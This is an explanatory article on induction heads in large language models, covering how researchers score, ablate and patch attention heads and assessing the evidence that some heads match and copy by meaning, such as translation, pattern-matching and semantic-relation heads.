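# Induction heads that match and copy by meaning in large language models

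## How induction heads copy, and how researchers test what a head does

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the neural network behind large language models. When a text repeats itself, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the first such heads, found in two-layer toy models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals compute its output.

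The heads in those toy models copied literally, which meant the exact same text had to recur. Researchers have since reported heads in larger models that seem to copy by meaning, pairing a word with its translation or copying a whole word as one unit. These could be a new kind of head, or ordinary induction heads with richer inputs. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how a head works and what the standard tests measure.

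### Tokens, the residual stream and the two circuits of a head

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is usually split into several, often at points unrelated to meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Meta's open model Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Capitalization can also change the number of tokens, as with "Hawaii", which is two tokens, and "hawaii", which is four.

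At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which comes from a matrix $W_E$, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. MLP layers work on one position at a time. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that run in parallel and separately add their outputs to the residual stream.

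Elhage and colleagues showed that a head comes apart into two operations. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_{QK}\, x), \qquad h(x)_i = W_{OV} \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head, working at position $i$, gives to position $j$, and $h(x)_i$ is what it adds to the residual stream at $i$. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, $x$ is just the embeddings, so both operations become tables over the vocabulary:

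$$\text{QK circuit: } W_E^T W_{QK} W_E \qquad\qquad \text{OV circuit: } W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Each entry of the QK circuit gives how strongly one token attends to another. Each entry of the OV circuit gives how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each circuit is a table of some 2.5 billion entries. The two circuits are independent in that, once a head attends to a position, the effect on the output depends only on what is there and how much attention it gets, not on why the head attended to it. The way a head matches can therefore differ from the way it copies.

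### Literal induction on one word

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "waxwing", a bird's name split into the three tokens w, ax and wing. Suppose "waxwing" appears once in a text and a second w token appears some lines later.

Two heads in different layers produce the copy. The early one is a previous-token head. At the first ax, it attends one position to the left and writes a record into the residual stream that the preceding token was w. The later one is the induction head. At the second w, it compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The current token matches the record at the first ax, so the head attends there and its OV circuit raises the logit of ax. Once the model has produced ax, the same procedure at that position yields wing.

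Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of the earlier head enters the "key", the side of the comparison that belongs to the earlier position. In the algebra the QK circuit gains a term

$$W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E$$

whose entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ gives the attention from a current $a$ to any position that $b$ precedes. Literal induction needs large values on the diagonal, where $a = b$. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never stood together in the training data. A one-layer model cannot carry it out, since it has no earlier head to write the record.

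*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who tested the account on two-layer models. He replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the damage from removing the head this undid. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one position back recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Letting the rule match two tokens in a row recovered a further 10%. About a quarter remained unexplained, even though these are about the simplest models that have induction heads.

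### Two scores on repeated random tokens

In a large model, MLP layers and many earlier heads come between the embeddings and a given head, so a table over the vocabulary no longer describes what the head does. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that induction would predict next (prefix matching), and its output must increase the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

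The tokens are random so that only copying from the first half of the sequence can predict the second half. In an ordinary paragraph, a head could look like an induction head merely by attending to earlier words that would plausibly fit next. Random tokens rule this out because none of them is a plausible next word.

A recent recipe comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), which applies it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The sequence is $R = 50$ random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At the second occurrence of the $i$-th token, literal induction would attend to position $i+1$ in the first half, so the prefix-matching score of a head is

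$$\text{the average over } i \text{ of } A[\,R+i,\; i+1\,]$$

taken over 30 such sequences. A perfect head scores 1. "Random" does not mean the same thing everywhere, which makes raw scores hard to compare between papers. This recipe draws from the middle of the vocabulary. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses the 100 most common English tokens, and Feucht and colleagues shuffle the tokens of real documents, to avoid tokens that the model hardly met in training. They also weight attention by the length of the vector that the head would move from each position. Heads with nothing to match tend to rest on the first token, where that vector is small, and the weighting discounts this idle attention.

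Copying has two usual measures. One works from the weights and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the OV circuit:

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

A positive eigenvalue means that a combination of tokens raises its own logits, so a value of 1 is evidence of copying throughout. Elhage and colleagues do not treat this as proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some tokens it should copy. The other measure uses the head's output on the repeated sequence. In the 2026 recipe, it is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token, expressed as a z-score against 512 random tokens that do not occur in the sequence.

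Neither property alone is enough to identify an induction head. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, 10 of 12 heads copied significantly, but none could have been an induction head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) finds that most "name-mover" heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, which supply a person's name at the end of a sentence, also write along the direction of the next token when random tokens repeat.

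*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* counts a head as an induction head if it lies above the 95th percentile on both scores, and 7 of the model's 1,024 heads do. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass by chance. The properties therefore go together, but most heads that score high on one do not score high on the other. Olsson and colleagues likewise found a continuum of scores, with a less sharp division in their full-size models than in their small ones. In a large model, induction heads are therefore the heads that rank above a cut-off the researcher chooses.

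The test measures only exact repetition, which limits what it can show about matching by meaning. A head that responded only to "dog" after "chien" would score near zero, and a head that passes may well do other things on ordinary text.

### Words of several tokens

Literal induction copies one token at a time, which works for "waxwing" because the second occurrence has the same three tokens in the same order. A translation may have different tokens, and a different number of them. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "pommes de terre", which they show as four tokens, and "potatoes", which is two (pot and atoes). Suppose the French phrase is in the text and the model has just written pot. The head cannot find an earlier position that stores pot as the preceding token. Looser matching would not help much, because none of the four French tokens corresponds to atoes. A head that translates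 by induction therefore needs the whole phrase to be represented somewhere.

There is evidence for such a place at the word's last token. A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so at "Space" it cannot yet distinguish the Space Needle from *Space Jam*. Meng and colleagues (2022) found that facts about the Space Needle gather at its final token, "le". Feucht and colleagues (2024) then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the hidden state (the residual stream at one position after one layer) and predict which token is at that position or nearby. The probes' accuracy for both the current token and the ones before it fell sharply within the early layers at the final token of a name such as *Star Wars*, but not at other positions. The result held for Llama-2-7b on 5,063 factual prompts and on about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia, and Llama-3-8b behaved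 similarly.

Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a sign that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole. The inference is reasonable, but the probes show only that information about token identity disappears, not that a representation of meaning replaces it. Erasure is also an unreliable way to detect words. When the researchers used it to find sequences in Wikipedia text, 44.9% of those found with Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with 5% for Llama-3-8b, where they found longer expressions and pieces of code instead. They tested only English text and Llama models.

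If a word's meaning is represented at its last token, a head could retrieve the whole word in one step by attending to that token. For "waxwing", it would attend to "wing" when a literal induction head would attend to the next token to be copied, a difference that researchers can see in attention patterns.

### Attribution, ablation and patching

Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix, $W_U\, h(x)_i$, to show which next-token logits the head directly raises or lowers. It takes little compute, but it ignores what later layers do with that output, including removing it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which later heads cancelled about 90% of one first-layer head's output. In a sentence about a cupboard, a preference for "bottom" over "top" was attributed to that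 first-layer head. When they fed the head unrelated text instead, the attributed preference stayed the same, so it cannot have come from the sentence.

To ablate a head, researchers set its output to zero or to its average over many texts, then measure how the model's performance changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. If the model then fails at a task, it needed something in the head's output, but ablation removes the whole output at once, so the failure does not show which part mattered. The result also depends on how the head is ablated. Olsson and colleagues mostly used a "pattern-preserving" ablation, which keeps the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. Ablating a previous-token head this way would not change where an induction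 head attends, even though the induction head's attention normally depends on the previous-token head's output.

A head can matter a good deal in the intact model even if ablating it causes only a small drop in performance, because other heads can compensate. For the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small help supply "Mary". When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit margin of "Mary" over "John" changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds such compensation across model sizes and families, though the repair is imperfect.

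Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one head's output, and substitutes it for the same head's output during a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the saved output carried information about which landmark the sentence names. When a model does a task on a clean prompt but fails on a corrupted one, researchers can patch in either direction. Copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the clean run shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

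Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. When both prompts need a city name, a component that registers this need does the same thing in both runs, so patching misses it. Any patching result therefore depends on the choice of prompts. This includes the concept copying score, a patching measure that Feucht and colleagues use to identify heads that copy whole words.

### What "matching in meaning" can refer to

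Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads in large models also complete patterns whose parts are similar but not identical, a hypothesis usually called fuzzy induction. That proposal and its successors combine several claims, and an experiment can support one without supporting the others.

If an induction head matches by meaning, the QK circuit's table for induction has large entries off the diagonal as well as on it, so a current "dog" matches a record of "chien". The OV circuit determines what the head copies, and if it copies by meaning, attending to "maison" raises the logit of "house". Scherlis saw a little of this in his two-layer models, where the induction head's OV circuit copied tokens with some spread to semantically similar ones.

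A head may copy a single token or a representation of a whole word, from which later layers produce the tokens one by one. It can copy a whole word even when the matching is strictly literal. For example, a head could copy all of "waxwing" after an exact match on the token before it.

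## The translation and pattern-matching heads reported by Anthropic in 2022

Olsson and colleagues put forward fuzzy induction in March 2022 as part of a larger claim. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large models, that is, most of the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Literal copying alone would be an unlikely explanation, since most texts do not repeat themselves word for word. The rule they had in mind was looser:

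$$[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B], \qquad A^* \approx A,\; B^* \approx B$$

$A^*$ and $A$ are similar in some embedding space, so they can be different tokens. If $A^*$ is a French word and $A$ is its English equivalent, the rule translates a sentence word by word. The head matches the current English word to its French equivalent, attends to the next French word, and completes the text with that word's English translation. Olsson and colleagues compare the rule to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts that a new case will be followed by whatever followed the most similar earlier case.

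The fourth of Anthropic's six arguments for the larger claim is about meaning. Its evidence is individual heads that pass the random-token test for induction and also do something more abstract. These heads come from the largest model in the study, which has 13 billion parameters and 40 layers with 40 heads each. Anthropic's researchers say this evidence shows only that the claim is plausible.

### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

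| Head | Layer (of 40) | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head serves as a baseline. Olsson and colleagues gave the model the opening of a Harry Potter novel and then repeated its first few sentences. The head attended to the earlier occurrence and predicted the names "Dursley" and "Potters", the phrase "a small son" and finally the repeated sentences in full.

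The text for the translation head was "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen", followed by the same sentence in French and German. Literal copying produces a straight diagonal line in a plot of which position attends to which, because the attended position moves forward one token with each token of the repeat. The translation head's line wanders around the diagonal. The three languages order their words differently and split them into different numbers of tokens, so the attended position jumps around in the earlier sentences.

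The rule as stated does not easily explain those jumps. The German sentence ends "den ich je gesehen habe", literally "that I ever seen have". At "gesehen" (seen), the rule would have the head attend to whatever follows "seen" in English, which is the full stop. But the next German word, "habe", corresponds to "'ve", which comes before "ever seen". Olsson and colleagues describe the head as attending to the tokens that come next in meaning. To do that where the word order differs, the head needs more than a match on the preceding word. The model may have already partly predicted the next word, with the head matching this prediction to an earlier word with the same meaning. That would be alignment between two texts rather than induction. The prefix-matching score of 0.85 shows that the head can match on the preceding token when the tokens are random, but not whether it does so between English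 and German.

Olsson and colleagues point out that other systems show similar alignment. Earlier translation models often attend to the word they are about to translate, and speech recognisers to the stretch of audio they are about to transcribe. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports "source heads" that, on average over 100 samples, concentrate their attention on the source-language tokens in translation between Chinese and English. This average shows which text the heads read from, but it cannot distinguish induction from alignment.

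For the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote a list in which each line names two things and ends in a label:

- a month and an animal: 0
- a month and a fruit: 1
- a colour and an animal: 2
- a colour and a fruit: 3

A line might read "June lion: 0" or "blue cherry: 3", where the number is a label for the two words' categories. Anthropic looked at where the head attends from the colon, just before the model has to supply the label. Literal induction on the colon can't pick out the right earlier lines, because they all have a colon too. The head needs the categories of both words to be present at the colon, and a record of each earlier line's categories at the position it attends to. Earlier layers must have moved this information to those positions.

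The head often gave little attention to lines that shared a word but not the pattern. From "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions.

Some arithmetic helps in judging that figure. If the four kinds of line are equally common, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels would reach 25%, and one that matched only the second word's category would reach 50%. So 65% takes some use of both categories. It does not take a representation of the combination, such as "month and animal". Suppose each matching category simply adds 1.43 to the attention score. A line that matches on both then gets $e^{2.86}$, a line that matches on one gets $e^{1.43}$, and the share of attention on fully matching lines is

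$$\left(\frac{e^{1.43}}{1 + e^{1.43}}\right)^2 \approx 0.65$$

Two separate and rather loose matches would therefore be enough.

The pattern-matching head is fuzzy in a narrower sense than the translation head. Only its matching is abstract, because the label it copies is the same digit the model has to write. In translation, the output also has to be in a different language from the text being copied.

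The head's location is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues put it in layer 8 in their table but in layer 26 in their text, and the web version of the paper still had both numbers in July 2026. Layer 8 would be more typical, since most induction heads in this model form in the first half of the layers, but this does not settle which number is correct. The location matters for explaining how the head works, because earlier layers must recognise that January is a month and carry this information to the colon, and a head in layer 8 has far fewer layers before it than one in layer 26.

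### The translation head's low copying score

The translation head's copying score of 0.20 indicates that it does copy, but also substantially raises the logits of other tokens. The score runs from −1, for a head that raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, for a head that raises only the logit of the token it attends to. To compute it, Olsson and colleagues convert the head's output on a sequence of 25 random tokens directly into logits, then compare the increase for the attended token with the increases for all tokens in the sequence. A head that raised all 25 equally would score about −0.9. By the scaling they describe, 0.20 means that roughly half of the total increase goes to the attended token, compared with nine-tenths or more for the literal copying head.

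The score cannot show that the spillover is copying by meaning, where the head would raise "dog" as well as "chien". It counts only the 25 tokens in the sequence, and a random sequence will rarely contain a word together with its translation. The other tokens that the head raised were mostly unrelated to the one it attended to.

The head's early position may be a better explanation. Like any direct logit attribution, the score leaves out the effect of later layers, and 33 layers follow the translation head. If those layers turn its output into a word, converting that output directly to logits will give noisy results. Olsson and colleagues suspect this happened with the translated sentence, where the head sometimes attended to the matching word without directly raising the logit of the correct translation. Overall, its direct contributions still favoured the correct words.

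Alternatively, the head may attend to the right place but contribute little to the translation. An ablation or patching experiment could distinguish the two possibilities. Without one, the high prefix-matching score is good evidence about where the head attends, but the evidence about what it copies is much weaker.

### How one head could do both jobs

A head that matches by meaning can still pass a test of literal copying, as an invented example shows. Suppose the current token is "dog". Earlier in the text, "barks" came after "dog", and in a French passage "aboie" (barks) came after "chien" (dog). The head gives "barks" a score of 4, "aboie" a score of 3 and two unrelated words a score of 0. The softmax turns these scores into shares of attention, and "barks" gets the largest share.

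| Attended word | Score | Share of attention | Share without the literal repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "barks", after "dog" | 4 | 0.71 | none |
| "aboie", after "chien" | 3 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| First unrelated word | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Second unrelated word | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

When the text contains the literal repeat, the head looks like an ordinary induction head. Without the repeat, the same weights make it act as a translation head. Only the differences between attention scores matter, and each extra point multiplies a word's share of attention relative to the others by about 2.7.

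The standard test uses random tokens, which contain no translations, so this head would look purely literal in it. The example here has only two unrelated words. With fifty, the French word's share of attention without the literal repeat would drop from 0.91 to about 0.29, so a head in real text needs larger gaps between attention scores. The example also covers only attention. The head's own OV circuit or a later layer still has to turn "aboie" into "barks".

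### General algorithm or richer inputs

Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for heads that do both. The first is that the head carries out a general algorithm, which produces literal copying when the text repeats. They note that translating English into English is the same as copying it. In terms of the example, the head has a single measure of similarity, on which a translation scores 3 and an identical word scores 4.

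In the second explanation, the difference comes from the head's inputs. The head may receive both information about the tokens themselves and a representation from earlier layers that "dog" and "chien" share. It copies literally when it uses the token information and more abstractly when it uses the shared representation. The score of 4 might then consist of 3 points for the shared meaning and 1 for the identical token, while the translation gets only the 3 points.

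Both can be true, since the first describes what the head achieves and the second describes where the inputs come from. But researchers can test the second, because if the score is the sum of a literal part and an abstract part, they should be able to find the parts separately and remove one.

By 2022, Olsson and colleagues had taken apart induction heads in small models without MLP layers, but they had no comparable method for large models with MLP layers. They guessed that the more complex heads use more complicated QK terms than a match on the previous token, and that these heads match and copy abstract linguistic features instead of exact tokens. Their guess is closer to the second explanation.

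They also did not ablate any heads in their full-scale models, which they say would have taken too much computation. They ran each of their other ablations on 10,000 texts at every saved stage of training. Larger models have more heads to ablate and are slower to run, so the computation needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than the size of the model. That explains why they did not ablate every head, but ablating just the translation head in the finished model would have taken far less computation and would have shown whether the model translates worse without it.

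The three example heads were also hand-picked from 1,600. Olsson and colleagues write that they found many induction heads that translate, but they do not say how many, or how many induction heads do not translate. The paper includes an outside replication by Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, who found likely induction heads in the public models GPT2-XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B. His examples showed literal copying on the same repeated Harry Potter passage.

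### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Three years later, Anthropic had a method relevant to the second explanation. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few "features". A feature is a direction that tends to be active for something recognisable, such as the name of an aunt or uncle.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah describes the induction circuit in terms of features. For any feature X, there can be a related feature prev(X), which means that X was present one token earlier, and another, say(X), which makes the model produce X. In an induction head, the QK circuit matches X with prev(X) at an earlier token, and the OV circuit writes the "say" feature for whatever feature is present there. X can be a specific token, but it doesn't have to be. If X is "a word for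 dog, in any language", the same circuit performs fuzzy induction.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use features to take apart the attention score itself. The score before the softmax is linear in the residual stream at each of the two positions. If features $f_i$ are active with strength $a_i$ at the current position $q$ and $b_i$ at the earlier position $k$, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

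$$x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k \;=\; \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \left(f_i^T W_{QK} f_j\right) \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

The largest terms in the sum show which pairs of features made the head attend where it did.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. One prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". A literal induction head could do this, but the heads involved matched more generally. They attended more to names of any kind, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" position, but only in these heads' QK circuits. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead. The abstract match was therefore necessary even where a literal one was available. The researchers had to intervene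 on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, probably because other heads take over when some stop attending.

A second prompt fits the explanation better. It mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". A literal pair of features, "Mary" at the current position and "token after Mary" at the earlier one, contributes to the score. So does an abstract pair, with "name of aunt or uncle" at both positions. Crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. Literal and abstract matches therefore add up within one score, much like the 3 points and 1 point in the invented example.

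This supports the second explanation, but only in one model and for one kind of match. Kamath and colleagues did not test translation. Their method explains the score at each position but does not directly explain the competition between positions, which determines where the attention goes. The error terms can also be large enough to matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses this last problem by finding the features differently, and it also measures the share of the score that those features leave unexplained. Its two case studies concern heads that pick out semantic categories and heads that track which items belong together, not induction heads.

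Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test so far in *HeadVis*, also on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They describe fuzzy induction as ordinary induction on features, and examine one head that matches rhymes. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The strongest feature pair links an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break after an "ee" sound. The same head also does standard induction. At the "'m" of a repeated "I'm", it attends to the token that came after the earlier "I'm".

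The rhyme head's OV circuit turns "the current token is a line break" into "say a line break", as in literal copying. All of the head's abstraction is therefore in the matching and comes from features that earlier layers supply, as the second explanation proposes. Unlike the Aunt Sally experiment, the analysis of the rhyme head includes no intervention.

Luger and colleagues also found that induction heads in Haiku's early layers mostly copy literally, while those in the middle layers are fuzzier. This fits the idea that abstract matching depends on earlier layers to prepare its inputs. The 2022 translation head, in layer 7 of 40, is fairly early for that pattern, though the two models may differ. Scores based on exact repetition tend to miss the fuzzier middle-layer heads.

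Their paper also describes an early head in Haiku that does three unrelated things. It attends from the second half of a year such as 1776 to the first half, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from one line break to the previous one. The three behaviors form distinct clusters in plots of the head's activations. Literal copying and translation could also be separate functions that share one head's weights, a possibility that Olsson and colleagues did not consider. Neither would then be a special case of the other. Testing this would require the same kind of analysis on a head that translates.

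No one has yet published that analysis. Luger and colleagues report heads that match words across languages, and others that match antonyms or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", but they give the feature pairs only for the rhyme head. The rhyme head's result does not carry over easily to translation. A rhyme head can copy literally because a line break is the right output after either line. A translation head that copied literally would make the French word more likely in the middle of an English sentence. To translate correctly, either its OV circuit has to write something more abstract than a token, or later layers have to do the translating. In 2025, Feucht and colleagues found that translation in open models such as Llama-2-7b depends mainly on a separate set of heads from those that copy tokens verbatim.

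## Heads that supply a related word (Ren and colleagues, 2024)

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) report what they call semantic induction heads in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*. These heads attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word, whereas translation heads raise the probability of a word with the same meaning. When a text mentions a nice pen for writing, for example, a semantic induction head might attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "writing", which is what a pen is for, or "nice", which modifies it.

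Literal induction pairs two tokens because one followed the other earlier in the text. Ren and colleagues instead pair tokens by a grammatical or semantic relation, such as "pen" and "writing". Their definition covers what a head outputs and has no counterpart to prefix matching, so the head can attend to "pen" from any token and for any reason. A head that supplied "writing" every time it attended to "pen" would qualify without finding a repeated pattern, so the word "induction" fits loosely. These heads also differ from the concept induction heads of Feucht and colleagues, which copy a whole word rather than supply a related one.

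### The relation index

Ren and colleagues write each relation as a triple, such as (pen, Used-for, writing). They look for heads that attend to the first word, "pen", then measure how strongly those heads favour the related word, "writing".

To meet the attention condition, the head's attention from the current token to "pen" must be more than 2.2 times its attention to any other token. Ratios above 2.2 were rare in their model, and thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5 gave a similar set of heads. Because the condition uses a ratio, a head can pass with only 12% of its attention on "pen", as long as no other token gets more than 5%.

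The second step projects the head's OV output onto the vocabulary. With $j$ for the current position and $o$ for the position of the related word,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U W_{OV}\, x_j), \qquad q_k = \max(p_k - \bar{p},\, 0), \qquad \text{relation index} = \frac{q_o}{\sum_{k=1}^{j} q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the token at position $k$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all tokens up to the current one. Subtracting the average and discarding negative values leaves only the tokens to which the head gives an above-average probability. The index is the related word's share of the remaining total. If the related word has several tokens, Ren and colleagues add up its tokens' shares. They then average the index over all current tokens that meet the attention condition and over all triples with the same relation.

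Suppose the text so far has four tokens and the head attends to "pen":

| Token | Probability | Excess over the mean of 0.05 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "writing" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| "pen" | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| "nice" | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| "a" | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The index is about 0.83 for the Used-for relation and 0 for the modifier relation. A head that copied "pen" would score low on both, so the index distinguishes supplying a related word from copying.

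However, the index is a poor measure of the effect's size. Dividing all four probabilities by a thousand leaves the shares unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to each. A head that slightly but consistently favors "writing" can therefore score as high as one that changes the model's prediction. The index also compares only tokens already in the text, so a high value means that the head picks a related word out of the context, not that it retrieves one learned in training.

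### The current token or the attended one

The formula uses $x_j$, the vector of the current token, but what a head writes when it attends to "pen" depends on the vector at "pen". Taken literally, the formula gives what the head would write if it attended to the current token, regardless of where it actually attends. That result could not support the claim that the head supplies "writing" when it attends to "pen".

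The subscript may be a mistake. Ren and colleagues model their calculation on the copying score in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), a study of the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B. That study runs a sequence through the whole head and reads the output at the current position, which is the right place because the output there already contains what the head gathered from the tokens it attended to. If Ren and colleagues did the same, their index does depend on attention, although a head with 12% of its attention on "pen" may get most of its output from other tokens. But they describe the OV output as independent of the attention pattern, which agrees with the formula as printed. The published description fits either reading, and deciding between them would require the code they ran.

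### Relations in InternLM2-1.8B

The main experiment used InternLM2-1.8B, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads. The text came from the AGENDA test set, which has 1,000 paragraphs, each with a knowledge graph of the relations between the things it mentions. Ren and colleagues split the paragraphs into sentences and used a parser to find three grammatical relations. A head qualifies for one of these relations if it attends to a verb and raises the output score of the verb's subject or object, or attends to a word and raises the score of the word's modifier.

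For subjects and objects, some heads reached an index close to 0.4, and the values for modifiers were slightly lower. About ten heads stood out for objects, while the subject relation was spread over more heads. As a baseline, Ren and colleagues replaced the related word in every triple with the tenth token of the text, and the index stayed below 0.1.

That baseline is low partly because the shares of all tokens up to the current one add up to 1, so with ten or more tokens the average share is at most 0.1. Real subjects often come much earlier in a text, where the average is higher. In "We propose a model", a head at "a" can attend to only three tokens, so each would get a third of the total on average. Comparing with 0.1 makes the heads look more selective than they may be. But the low baseline doesn't explain why about ten heads stand out for objects, which suggests a real preference. A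 fairer baseline would use an unrelated token at the same position as the related word.

Adjacency could also produce high scores. A previous-token head may have recorded at "pen" that "nice" came just before, and a later head that reads this record will raise "nice" without representing grammar. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, show how much neighbouring words can matter for a related measure, the share of grammatically linked pairs that a head's strongest attention connects. In Llama 3 8B, the best head connected 83% of pairs such as "book" and "of" in "book of science", but only 42% once they excluded immediate neighbours. Ren and colleagues did not exclude neighbours. But adjacency is unlikely to be the main explanation for their scores, because modifiers had the lowest index of the three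 relations even though English modifiers usually stand right beside the word they modify.

The semantic relations came from the knowledge graphs: Part-of, Compare, Used-for, Feature-of, Hyponym-of (being a kind of something), Evaluate-for and Conjunction. Since names often have several tokens, Ren and colleagues replaced each name with a capital letter. They also removed the most frequent function words. Between 5 and 15 of the model's 384 heads stood out for each relation. Some scored high in both directions, raising the second letter when attending to the first and the first when attending to the second.

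The replacement makes these results hard to interpret. Once "B" replaces a parser and "C" replaces a translation system, the model can infer that one is used for the other only from the few remaining content words. A head that raises the logits of all the other capital letters in the sentence whenever it attends to one would also get a high index in both directions. Pairing the letters in each sentence at random would show how much of the index comes from this effect. The notation is also a problem because it defines $x$ as the token's embedding. The embedding of "B" is the same in every sentence, so the index can reflect a relation between letters only if Ren and colleagues actually used the residual stream.

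Ren and colleagues also counted how often each head had the highest index for an individual triple. The same 5 to 15 heads tended to rank highest, and some ranked highest for several relations, including head 4 in layer 2 for the grammatical ones. They suggest that the model does not divide relations the way people do. But heads that respond to something less specific, such as content words or capital letters, would produce the same overlap.

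### Three levels of in-context learning during training

To connect these heads to in-context learning, Ren and colleagues trained a 20-layer model from scratch, with 16 heads per layer, and saved it every 200 steps. Each step covered about 4.1 million tokens. They distinguish three levels of in-context learning:

- Loss reduction is in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' sense, better predictions later in a text.
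- Format compliance means that the model answers a few-shot prompt with the right kind of token, even if the answer is wrong.
- Pattern discovery means that the answer itself is right.

The prompts for the last two levels resemble the lists that Anthropic gave its pattern-matching head. In the simplest task, a fruit followed by a month is labeled 0 and a month followed by a fruit is labeled 1, as in "apple, January: 0". Other tasks have four or nine classes. In another group, the answer is "true" or "false" depending on whether two words have a given relation, such as verb and object or part and whole.

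| Training steps | Tokens (billions) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0 | Loss reduction begins; the relation index of some heads starts to rise |
| 200 | 0.8 | The copying scores of some heads start to rise |
| 400 | 1.6 | Format compliance appears on two-class tasks |
| 600 to 800 | 2.5 to 3.3 | It appears on four-class and nine-class tasks |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | Format is almost always right with 20 examples; some copying scores start to fall |
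| 1,400 | 5.7 | With 20 examples, the model gets many class labels right |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 4.1 to 8.2 | The relation index of other heads starts to rise |
| 2,000 | 8.2 | Accuracy on true-or-false tasks starts to rise |

Ren and colleagues infer that copying is responsible for the first two levels and that semantic induction heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. Many of these heads form at about the same time as pattern discovery. The fall in some copying scores would fit this account, since copying an earlier label often gives the wrong answer.

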